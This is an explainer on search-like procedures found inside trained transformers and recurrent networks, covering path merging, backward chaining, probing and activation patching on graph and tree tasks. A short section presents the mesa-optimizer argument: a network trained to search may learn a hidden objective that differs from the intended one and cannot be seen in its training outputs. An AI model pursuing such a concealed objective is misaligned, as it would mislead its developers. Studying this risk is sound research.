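# Search-like mechanisms in trained neural networks that match no textbook algorithm

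## Search, optimization and how researchers look inside networks

Some neural networks learn to find a path through a graph or plan a sequence of moves. When researchers examine the computation inside such a network, they sometimes find a procedure that resembles search, in that it covers many possible routes and ends with one that reaches the goal. In several well-studied cases, the procedure matches no textbook algorithm. These cases include small transformers trained on graph and tree problems, recurrent networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and chess networks.

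Search, in the broad sense, means finding an answer by considering alternatives and keeping those that pass a test or score well. Optimization is search that compares the alternatives by score. Researchers disagree about how strictly to define both terms. This matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because a well-known argument about dangerous AI systems starts from the possibility that a trained network itself performs a search.

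### Standard algorithms on a small graph

A graph has eight nodes, A to H, and seven one-way edges. Four edges form the chain A→B→C→D→E, and the other three lead from A to a dead end, A→F→G→H. Starting at A, a network must name the next node on the path to E, which is B. The edges near A don't distinguish B from F, because each of these nodes has one edge in from A and one edge out. How could a network find the answer in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers?

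Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on this task with larger graphs. They point out that the difficulty remains even when a network writes out its route one node at a time. In the worst case, the network still has to look ahead within a single forward pass, or it may write F and reach the dead end.

An ordinary computer program can solve the problem in several standard ways. Breadth-first search keeps a queue of nodes it has found but not yet explored. It takes the oldest node from the queue, adds that node's unexplored successors to the end, and records which node led to each. Starting from A, it reaches every node one edge away, then every node two edges away, and so on until it reaches E. The records then give the path in reverse: E, D, C, B, A. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes and backs up when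 it reaches a dead end. If it picked F first, it would go through G and H, return to A and only then try B.

Bidirectional search runs two searches at once, one forward from the start and one backward from the goal, and stops when they meet. On this graph they meet at C, after two rounds. Bidirectional search visits only slightly fewer nodes than a forward search here, but the difference grows fast with distance. If every node has two branches in each direction and the goal is ten steps away, a forward search covers on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes, while two five-step searches cover about 2 × 2⁵ = 64.

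Value iteration comes from the theory of sequential decisions, and it assigns numbers to nodes instead of tracing a path. Hold the goal E at 1 and start every other node at 0. In each round, replace the value of every other node n by

V(n) = 0.9 × the highest current value among the nodes that n's edges lead to.

The factor 0.9, called the discount, makes a distant goal worth less than a near one. A node with no outgoing edges, such as H, stays at 0. Value spreads backward from E one edge per round. Once it has spread far enough, the route follows the successor with the highest value at each step. From A, it goes to B, which has a value of 0.729, rather than F, which has a value of 0.

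| Round | Breadth-first search: newly reached | Bidirectional search: forward / backward | Value iteration: newly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, F | B, F / D | D = 0.9 |
| 2 | C, G | C, G / C (the searches meet) | C = 0.81 |
| 3 | D, H | finished | B = 0.729 |
| 4 | E (goal) | finished | A = 0.656 |

A* and Monte Carlo tree search also come up often in this literature. A* resembles breadth-first search but always extends the node with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, evaluates them by repeated trials, and passes the results back up the tree so that promising moves are explored more often in later trials. The game-playing system MuZero applies this method to a model of its environment.

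### Transformers and recurrent networks

All of these programs loop until they are done. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so how far it can search depends on what one layer can do.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes its input as a sequence of tokens. For the graph above, the sequence could list the two ends of each edge and then name the goal and the start. At every token position the network holds a vector of numbers, the activations at that position, and each layer updates these vectors by adding to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the update as

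h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at all positions after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the activations once the layer has added its attention output. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position on its own. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value. The weight that position t gives to position t′ depends on how well the query at t matches the key at t′ (their dot product, rescaled so that the weights over all positions sum to one), and position t then receives the values from all positions in proportion to those weights.

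Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers can carry out depth-first search one written step at a time. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so in the edge B→C, the position of C then holds both ends of the edge. The second layer can match the current node against the first end of each edge to find the edges that leave it. Two layers can do this with a width (attention heads times vector length times numerical precision) that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes, while a single layer needs a width that grows with the square of that number.

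Each layer of a network can extend a search by more than one edge, because it can double the distance already covered. Breadth-first search advances only one edge per round, so a network that did one such round per layer would need more than eight layers to find a goal nine edges away. Suppose the activations record, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of at most two edges joins them. One more round can combine these records. If A reaches C within two edges and C reaches E within two, then A reaches E within four. On the example graph, the first round of combining adds A–C, B–D and C–E on the branch that leads to the goal, and the second adds A–D, B–E and A–E. After two rounds the record for B includes E and the record for F does not, which is enough to determine the answer. Attention suits this scheme because it can link any two positions directly. *Transformers, parallel computation,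 and logarithmic depth* (2024) contrasts this with graph neural networks, which pass information only along the edges of the graph and need far more layers to decide whether a graph is connected.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used the doubling idea to construct an explicit transformer. It has 17 preparatory layers, a block of two layers that runs once per doubling, and one final layer. A graph of n nodes needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers suffice for 128 nodes. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for 128 nodes. The layer count therefore describes what suitable weights could compute in principle and doesn't predict what a real language model will do. Ma and Sojoudi reach a similar conclusion about looking ahead during depth-first search. With k ≥ 3 layers, the horizon can be 1 + 2^(k−3) edges,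 which is 5 edges for five layers and 129 for ten. They proved that training can find their two-layer solution if the training examples are suitably chosen, but for the deeper networks they proved only that the right weights exist.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the size of the problem it can solve this way in one pass. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to a state it carries forward, so it can run for any number of steps. The Sokoban network that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before every move, keeping its state from one move to the next. Networks of this type solve more puzzles when given extra computation steps before their first move, an effect that *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays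 Sokoban* (2024) examines in detail.

Looped transformers fall between the two designs. They repeat a block of L layers R times, for an effective depth of L × R, and a user can raise R after training without changing any weights (*Loop, Think, & Generalize*, 2026). More loops do not always help. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues trained a simplified block with three loops to identify which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. The training graphs consisted of separate four-node chains. On 16-node chains, the same block got every pair right with six loops, missed connections with fewer, and reported false ones with more.

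Their analysis explains why. Each loop triples the number of steps over which the block spreads information along the graph. Because training stopped at three loops, it favoured weights that also add a weak, uniform link between all nodes, which lowers the error on whatever three loops leave unresolved. Further loops strengthen this link until unconnected nodes pass the threshold for being counted as connected. Breadth-first search stops when it finds the goal or runs out of nodes. Benefiting from more loops does not imply that a network has such a stopping rule.

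### Probes, ablation and patching

These constructions show what a network could do, but researchers have to inspect a trained network's activations to learn what it actually does. Those activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

One common tool is the probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal representations. For the graph task, a researcher could run the network on thousands of graphs, save the vector at the position of node B after the third layer, and train a classifier to predict from that vector alone whether B leads to the goal. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply the vector by a matrix of learned weights and add a constant to get the prediction. If such a probe does well on new graphs, the vector contains the information in an accessible form.

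The network may not use the information that the probe recovers, since later layers may never read it. The probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with the property, such as the number of edges that leave B. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a direct test on synthetic data in which a property varied at random and was irrelevant to the network's task. Probes still recovered the property with accuracy well above chance.

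A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. If the activations contained only a copy of the edge list, a large enough probe could learn to run breadth-first search on that copy, and its success would not show that the network had done any search. Researchers therefore prefer small probes and compare them with controls. Barez and colleagues describe a control in which the probe has to learn random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real property is weak evidence that the network represents that property. As a different control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw Sokoban board. It was much worse at predicting where the boxes would go than probes trained on the network's activations, so the network had already done most of the computation needed for the prediction.

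To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and watch the output. Ablation, the crudest of these interventions, replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Any damage to the output suggests that the activation mattered. But an activation carries many pieces of information at once, and ablation removes them all.

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which on the example graph would go like this:

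1. Run the network with H as the goal, for which the right answer is F, and save the activations.
2. Run it again on the same graph with E as the goal, for which the right answer is B, but overwrite the activation at one position in one layer with the saved one.
3. See whether the answer moves from B towards F.

Only the goal differs between the two runs, so a shift means that the patched activation carried information about the goal, or about something computed from the goal, and that later layers used that information. Repeating the experiment at every position and layer shows where the information is as the computation proceeds.

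The direction of the patch affects what a researcher can conclude. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish a clean run, which shows the behaviour under study, from a corrupted run, which does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. These tests can give different results. If a later component needs input from two attention heads together, corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting one does no harm, and a researcher who ran only that test on each head would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Trained networks do contain such backups, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up for about 70 per cent of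 the effect of an ablated one. In a network that works on many nodes at once, an ablation that leaves the behaviour intact is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part.

Probes and interventions work best together. A probe suggests what an activation represents, and altering that representation tests whether the output changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues first probed their Sokoban network for planned moves, then watched how the decoded plans developed, and finally altered the plans inside the network to see whether its moves followed. Even good results of this kind tend to be partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that the components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in it, so a network may also be using methods other than the one a paper describes.

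### Why alignment researchers ask whether a network searches

Training searches for network weights that score well on a task. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if training produces a network that also searches, in its case for plans or outputs that score well on an objective represented inside the network. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. No programmer writes its objective. Training favours whatever produces good results on the training examples, and more than one objective can do that. Suppose a network is trained to find routes to a goal in a graph, and in every training graph the goal happens to be the last node on the list of edges. A network that searched for routes to the last node would answer every training example correctly, but it would find routes to the wrong node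 in graphs where the goal was listed elsewhere. Its outputs on the training graphs could not reveal which objective it had. Hubinger and colleagues therefore defined an optimizer by its internal structure. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no optimization algorithm.

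## Transformers that merge sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal, then reconstructed the computation inside the networks that had learned the task. They report that these networks build up, at each node's position in the input, the set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer enlarges all of these sets at once by merging them with one another, whereas breadth-first search works outward from the start. They call this procedure exponential path merging because a set can double in size with each layer.

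### How the sets double

Write R_k(v) for the set that node v holds after k merges. At first, R_0(v) contains v itself and the nodes one edge away. In its ideal form, each merge then computes

R_{k+1}(v) = R_k(v) ∪ R_k(u), for every u in R_k(v).

The new set of v consists of its old set and the old sets of all the nodes that were in it. In a chain of nine nodes, 1→2→3→…→9, node 1 gains the most from the last node in its set, because that node's set extends farthest along the chain.

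| Merges so far | Set of node 1 | Last node in the set | Set of that last node | Reach of node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 1 edge |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 3 to 5 | 2 edges |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 to 9 | 4 edges |
| 3 | 1 to 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 edges |

Three merges extend the reach from one edge to eight, and on any graph each merge doubles the reach. If each node's set contains exactly the nodes reachable from it in at most r edges, and a node w is at most 2r edges from v, then some node u on a shortest path from v to w is at most r edges from v, and w is at most r edges from u. Since u is in v's set and w is in u's set, the merge adds w to v's set. It adds no node more than 2r edges away, because it joins two paths of at most r edges each. The reach starts at one edge, so it is 2^k edges after k merges, and a goal d edges away takes log₂ d merges, rounded up.

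An ordinary transformer layer can merge two sets. Suppose the vector at v has one coordinate for each node in the graph, with a positive number for every node in v's set and zero elsewhere. Attention finds u, and the layer adds u's vector to v's. A coordinate of the sum is positive if it was positive in either vector, so the sum represents the union of the two sets. The network that Ma and Sojoudi constructed stores its sets this way. Its first layer sets up a record for each edge, its second builds the one-edge sets, and its last chooses the move, which leaves k − 3 of its k layers for doubling. The step from the current node to its neighbour adds one more edge, which makes the horizon 1 + 2^(k−3).

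According to Saparov and colleagues, a position in the trained networks copies from one node at the edge of its set rather than from every node in it. On a chain this makes no difference, as the table shows. Where the paths from a node fork, a single copy extends only one of them, so the formula gives an upper limit on what a merge can add.

Once the sets are large enough, choosing the next step takes one comparison. After two merges on the eight-node graph from the previous section, B's set contains the goal E, but F's does not, so the answer is B. Each node's set can instead hold the nodes that lead to it. Then E's set is {A, B, C, D, E}, and the network picks the successor of A that appears in it, which is again B.

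This comparison does not measure distance. If both B and F led to E, both would pass, even if one route were much longer, whereas breadth-first search always finds a shortest path. The training task did not require shortest paths, since Saparov and colleagues accepted any node on a path to the goal.

Path merging also differs from the standard algorithms in how much it computes. The network builds sets for D and G, which are not part of the query, and it would build nearly the same sets for a different start and goal. It compares branches only at the end, which bears on whether the procedure counts as optimization. Path merging does resemble some known parallel algorithms, which a later section discusses.

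### Training graphs without shortcuts

Whether a transformer learned to solve these problems reliably depended on its training graphs. Saparov and colleagues measured the difficulty of a problem by its lookahead, the number of steps one has to search from the start to be certain which branch is right. The lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest path from the start that shares no other node with it, whichever is shorter. On the eight-node graph, the path to the goal has four edges and the other path has three, so the lookahead is three. After three steps, the branch through F has ended, so the right branch must be the one through B.

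They compared three ways of generating graphs. The simplest places the nodes in a line and gives each node between one and four parents, chosen at random from the nodes before it. Most of these graphs need almost no search, because the lookahead is usually one or two, and in graphs of 41 nodes it almost never exceeds six. The second method generates star graphs, in which several chains leave the start and the goal is at the end of one.

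The third kind, which they call balanced, begins with a chain from start to goal and adds other branches of about the same length. With only these branches, the start would be the only node without an incoming edge, and every other node would have exactly one. A network can exploit regularities like these instead of searching, so they added another chain leading into the start and more nodes with varying numbers of parents and children. They also shuffled the labels, so that a node's number was unrelated to its position in the graph, and made every lookahead equally common.

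They trained a separate six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on each kind of graph, using 883 million freshly generated examples. The network trained on simple random graphs did badly on deep problems, even at a lookahead of five, which occurred in its training data. The one trained on stars did fairly well on balanced graphs but less well on simple random ones. The one trained on balanced graphs reached near-perfect accuracy on all three kinds. When the balanced training graphs had lookaheads of at most 12, the network could also solve problems at 13 and 14, but none deeper.

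The result does not depend on the bare notation for edges. Training went much the same way in another experiment, where each edge was written as a sentence of the form "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and the model had to give the next step in a proof. Difficulty again grew with the size of the graph.

### Recovering the procedure

High accuracy on new graphs shows that a network has learned something general, but not which procedure it uses, since many would give the same answers. To identify the procedure, Saparov and colleagues took one input at a time and worked back from the answer. In the last layer, they changed each attention weight at the final position, once to zero and once to a large value. They kept the weights whose change lowered the score of the network's answer by more than a fixed threshold. They tried the large value because some positions attend to every token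 except the one that supplies the information. They then did the same for the earlier layers, keeping any weight that affected the answer or the weights they had already kept.

This gave them a list of attention links that mattered for one input. To learn why each link formed, they replaced a node's label with an unused one, or blanked out a position's marker, and checked whether the match between query and key changed. This showed which nodes the two linked positions must already hold information about. At the input, each position holds only its own label and place. Working up from there, they accepted a link only if earlier links could have delivered the information it relied on, and dropped links that had no route to the output.

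The analysis did not use the path-merging hypothesis until this stage. The researchers sorted the remaining links into merges of reachable sets and copies from nodes connected to the start or the goal, and discarded any other links. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that node's information to the final position. They analysed 2,000 inputs, 100 at each lookahead. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained networks, but the same analysis did not find path merging in a network with random weights.

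The comparison with random weights makes it unlikely that the method would detect path merging in any network. However, an unbroken series of merges does not prove that merging alone produces the answer. The analysis excluded links of other types, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use additional algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. Their interventions also changed attention weights and inputs, not the stored sets. Overwriting one node's set and checking whether the answer changes to match would test more directly whether the vectors store sets of reachable nodes.

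The distances over which the network copies are separate evidence of doubling. On 100 graphs with a lookahead of nine, nodes along the path mostly copied from the node one step before them in the first two layers, two steps before them in the third, and four steps before them in the fourth. Because each node collected information from nodes nearer the start, Saparov and colleagues interpret this as a search backward from the goal. In the network they had trained on lookaheads up to 12, two layers copied mainly in this direction and two mainly in the other. They suggest that the direction may depend on the network's random initial weights.

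The merges were also less efficient than the formula allows. A merge often used a smaller set when a larger one was available at the same layer. The network could still solve its training problems, because six layers are more than the deepest of them need. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed beyond 14, since training had never required the full doubling that would have let it search further.

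### Larger graphs, larger networks and written-out steps

The same training became unreliable on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size and 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero. Among the runs that learned it, the lowest test error rose at an increasing rate as the graphs grew.

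A shortage of layers is an unlikely cause. These networks had eight layers, and five doublings span 32 edges, more than any path in a 31-node graph can have. Weights that solve the problem exist, but training finds them less and less often.

Making the networks larger did not change this. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, networks with more parameters sooner reached a plateau where the error stopped falling, but the time they then took to get past it and solve the task had no visible relation to their size. Networks closer in design to current language models, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones, behaved the same way.

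Saparov and colleagues also had the network write out its search, so that each forward pass had less to compute. In one version, the network received the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far and had to output the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned from fewer examples, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers counted the extra computation each example required.

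The other version, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The network first picks a visited node that still has an unvisited successor, and then names such a successor. On large graphs, the networks did well at the first part and poorly at the second. This is surprising because naming a successor requires no lookahead, only finding the right edge in the list and checking that the search has not used it. So at least part of the difficulty with large graphs seems to come from reading the graph rather than searching it.

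### What the training data must contain

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why the training graphs matter so much. The network's task was to identify which pairs of nodes have a path between them in undirected graphs, whose edges run both ways. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can, with suitable weights, solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart. No such network with nonnegative weights can solve all graphs with distances of 3^L + 1.

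Each layer triples the reach because attention can compare whole sets of reachable nodes. If the sets of two nodes each extend r edges and overlap, the nodes are at most 2r edges apart. Copying the other node's set adds up to r more, for a total reach of 3r. This comparison relies on edges that run both ways. In a directed graph, two nodes may both lead to a third without any path between them, so overlapping sets don't show that the two nodes are connected by a path. In experiments, two-layer networks were reliable up to nine edges and three-layer networks up to 27, as the theory predicts.

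Ye and colleagues then study training graphs that exceed this limit. The network cannot connect the distant pairs by spreading information along edges, but it can reduce its error by guessing that two nodes are connected if each has many edges, which is usually right in random graphs. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it got almost none completely right when the graphs were two separate ten-node chains. After they removed every training graph with distances above nine, the same design also solved the chains. Removing too many graphs also did harm, because networks that never saw distances at the limit failed to generalize to them.

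These findings confirm that the training data determine whether a transformer learns to spread information along edges or relies on a shortcut, and they show that the network also needs enough layers. They don't explain why transformers failed on larger graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, where the networks had enough layers and the data excluded the obvious shortcuts.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) examines star graphs and gives a different explanation of why balanced graphs worked. A language model has to write out the chain that ends at the goal, and under standard training it picks the right chain no more often than chance. During training, the model sees the correct preceding nodes at every step, so it can predict every node after the first by looking up a single edge. Only the first node requires tracing the whole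 chain, so only one token in each example teaches the model to do this.

Frydenlund found several small changes that made the task learnable on small graphs, including placing the goal partway along a chain in some training examples and mixing graphs of different sizes. Both supply easier versions of the problem, from which the model can build up to the full one. Balanced graphs vary in shape and length, so on this account they helped by providing a range of easier problems as well as by removing shortcuts.

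None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew. Some models could name the first node of a chain correctly but still failed to connect it to the node at the other end, even though no choices remained. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing the chain together from a shuffled list of edges, which is consistent with the poor results on naming a successor. Frydenlund also warns against using graph tasks as a stand-in for search in general, because their difficulty may be specific to how researchers set them up.

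### Easy problems first

If easier problems help, training could progress from easy to hard. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that this can produce doubling in a related task, in which a network follows a chain of links to its end. In stage ℓ of training, layer ℓ learns to follow 2^(ℓ−1) links by joining two stretches of half that length from the layer below. The chains don't fork, so the network never has to choose a branch. But the proof does show that training can find a doubling scheme, which Ma and Sojoudi did not establish for their deeper networks.

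Saparov's group tested the idea on pretrained language models in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to give the next step of a proof in one forward pass, with no written reasoning. The curriculum began with small lookaheads and raised the maximum each time the model reached 98 per cent accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, reached 98 per cent on problems with lookaheads up to 256. When it trained on the full range of problems from the start, with the same amount of computation, it stayed near 45 per cent, close to what guessing between two branches would give.

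Huang and colleagues found that progress slows as training continues, and they estimated each model's maximum lookahead from the training curves. For three models from one family, the estimates were 51 for 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. Given equal computation, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a lookahead of 63 from its pretrained weights and 23 from random ones. The earlier finding that size does not help therefore applies to small networks trained from scratch on the full range of problems, not to transformers in general. The maximums are extrapolations, though, and the deepest problems had only two branches. The Qwen model reached a lookahead of only 72 with three branches and 64 with four, after the same amount of training that had taken it to 128 with two.

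The accuracy of these language models rules out the slowest alternative to merging reachable sets, which is advancing one edge per layer. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so it would fail on most problems with lookaheads up to 256 if it searched that way. Either its reach grows much faster, as in path merging, or it has found a shortcut that the problems allow. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

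Models that write out their reasoning also have limits on such problems. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) used the generator for balanced graphs to build tests with lookaheads from 2 to 800. The strongest reasoning models of that year did well up to a modest lookahead and then failed abruptly. Huang and colleagues note that the models still had tokens left when they failed.

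Saparov and colleagues also proposed looped transformers as a remedy. Yang and colleagues' results only partly support this proposal. Extra loops solve harder graphs, but too many create false connections. Training with more loops increases the number that can be run before this happens. Yang and colleagues used undirected graphs and a simplified block, so their results do not show whether looping would help on the directed task.

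### Connectivity without merging

A network can also answer questions about paths without building reachable sets layer by layer. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on a single fixed graph that never appeared in the input. Each training example consisted of two nodes and whether a path led from the first to the second. The network had to store what it learned about the graph in its weights and apply it to pairs it had not seen.

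This worked well on grids in which every edge leads one step up along one axis. In such a grid, a path leads from u to v exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than the same coordinate of u. A network that learns suitable coordinates for the nodes can therefore check for a path of any length by comparing two sets of numbers. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, accuracy on new pairs was close to 100 per cent, and larger networks generalized better.

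Transformers had more trouble learning graphs made of several separate chains. One coordinate per node is enough for a single chain but not for several, and Roy and Saparov suggest that such graphs are harder to capture with a few coordinates. Two per node would still be enough, as on the two-dimensional grid, so the difficulty seems to lie in learning suitable coordinates. With 100 nodes in ten chains, accuracy stayed near 80 per cent, and larger networks did no better. With 200 nodes or more in ten chains, accuracy approached 100 per cent, which Roy and Saparov attribute to the larger number of connected pairs in the training data. These experiments concern a graph stored in the weights, so they do not contradict the account of path merging, but they limit how far one can generalize from it, because a transformer can answer connectivity questions correctly without tracing any path.

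The transformers in *Spectral Journey* (2025) learned to produce shortest paths by comparing distances between learned representations of the edges. Transformers trained on binary trees instead repeat one operation layer by layer.

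## Networks that reason backward from the goal

In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so a network can find the path to a goal by starting at the goal and moving from parent to parent until it reaches its current position. Researchers call this backward chaining, a term from older work on symbolic AI. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri et al., 2024) found that a small transformer had learned to do this, one step per layer. For goals too far away to reach this way, the network had two other methods, one of which joined partial paths that it built in parallel.

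### Why going backward is easier in a tree

Brinkmann and colleagues gave their network the edges of a tree, then a goal node, then the root. The goal was always a leaf (a node with no children). The network had to write out the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. Each tree had 16 nodes, and no node had more than two children.

A seven-node tree illustrates the idea. Its edges are 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5, 5→6 and 5→7, and the goal is 7. Searching forward from the root requires choosing between 2 and 3, then between 4 and 5, then between 6 and 7. Working backward from the goal involves no choices, because the only parent of 7 is 5, the only parent of 5 is 3, and the only parent of 3 is 1. Three lookups give the whole path in reverse.

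Breadth-first search records which node led to each new one as it explores. It ends with the same lookups, following these records from the goal back to the start. In a tree, the edge list already contains these records, because each node can be reached only from its parent. A network that climbs from the goal therefore skips the exploration and does only the last step. The climb never considers alternatives, so on its own it is not search, even in the broad sense.

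This advantage depends on every node having a single parent. Suppose the graph gains an eighth node and the edge 8→5. A climb from 7 still reaches 5, but 5 now has two parents, 3 and 8. No edge leads into 8, so that branch is a dead end, and the climb faces the same kind of choice as a forward search. It could try one parent and return if that fails, as depth-first search does, or keep both and look for edges into either, as breadth-first search does. If it keeps both, it finds only the edge 1→3, which leads back to the root and identifies 3 as the right first step.

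If the extra edge were 2→5 instead, neither parent would be a dead end, but following only one could still fail. Once the network had written 3, climbing through 2 would bypass its current position. In the graphs that Saparov and colleagues used, many nodes had more than one parent, which may be why their networks collected whole sets of nodes.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) treats the two directions as separate tasks and proves that a one-layer transformer can learn both through training, provided it writes out its intermediate steps. Writing the path from the goal to the root takes one stage. Writing it from the root to the goal takes two, because the network first has to find the goal-to-root path and then reverse it.

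### One parent per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues' network could not write out intermediate steps, so it had to find each next node within a single forward pass. It has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, since the researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size.

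The first layer copies the first node of each edge into the position of the second, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. It also copies the goal into the last position, where the network will predict the next node. From the second layer on, the heads can act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the climb from the goal has reached, finds the edge that ends in that node, and copies the edge's first node into the last position.

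| Layer | Edge found | Path held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (copies the goal) | 7 |
| 2 | 5→7 | 5→7 |
| 3 | 3→5 | 3→5→7 |
| 4 | 1→3 | 1→3→5→7 |

The fourth layer reaches the current node, 1, so the next node to write is 3. In general, the head in layer ℓ adds the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, so six layers can climb five edges.

Linear probes support the account of the first layer. A probe that read the complete edge from the position of the edge's second node had an F1 score of 0.11 before that layer and 1.00 after it. F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. At the first node's position, the score reached only 0.19, because each position can attend only to earlier ones. The score for reading the goal from the positions on the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

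To test the climb itself, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a form of patching in which the hypothesis predicts which replacements will do no harm. If the head in layer ℓ contributes only the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, then its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree that has the same node in that place. They measured how much of the network's performance survived such a replacement as

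(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where the three losses belong to the altered network, to uniform guessing and to the intact network. For paths of up to five edges, close to 100 per cent survived. This is strong evidence, because a head that also passed on other information about the tree, and needed it, would have failed the test.

On longer paths, the same description still fitted the heads in the first four layers, but not those in the last two. Replacing the outputs of the heads in those last two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence.

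*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar climb in a five-layer model, where the number of layers equals the length of the path. That model also works at the last position of the input and stores the intermediate nodes there. It has to find the entire path from leaf to root before it can write the first node, and then it writes the path from root to leaf.

### Partial paths at spare positions

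A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, three times as many as the climb can cover. For distant goals, the network also climbs from other nodes, using input positions it no longer needs. Some of these positions hold only a comma, and others hold a node that the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens because they serve as working memory.

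Suppose the path to the goal is 1→2→3→…→10, with side branches along the way. After four layers, the last position holds 7→8→9→10. If a register position started at 7 and worked backward, it now holds 4→5→6→7. The two partial paths share node 7, so the network can copy the second into the last position and extend the path back by three edges at once. A third partial path ending in 4 would extend it to the root.

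The network starts these climbs before it has information about the goal, because the edges come first in the input and each position can attend only to earlier ones. The trained weights give each register position a default starting node. Position 36, for example, usually starts from the node labelled 6, unless that node is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. The labels are arbitrary, so a climb can begin anywhere in the tree, and those that begin off the route to the goal contribute nothing. Bidirectional search also joins partial paths, but it grows them from the start and the goal. No textbook algorithm starts from nodes unrelated to either. The path merging described in the previous section also builds partial paths without using the goal, but it extends them by merging at every layer. This network climbs one edge at a time and merges only in its last layers.

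A linear probe read the expected partial paths from the register positions after layer four with an F1 score of 92.8 per cent. The researchers inferred the expected path at each position from the attention patterns, so the probe confirms that the positions hold what the heads appear to copy there. To test whether the network uses these paths, they overwrote the register positions after layer four with activations from a different tree. They used trees where the current node had more than one child, so that the network had to choose between branches. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five, and a large one beyond that, where the climb from the goal can no longer reach the current node.

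It is less clear how the last layers find the overlap and join the paths. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* points out that Brinkmann and colleagues give convincing evidence for the partial paths but do not explain the exact circuit that merges them.

### A rule for choosing between branches

Overwriting the register positions left the network with some of its ability on long paths. Part of this remaining ability comes from a short look-ahead rule in the last two layers, which favors a child that has children of its own. The rule does not use the goal's identity. A leaf cannot lead to a distant goal, so if one of two children is a leaf, the other must be right.

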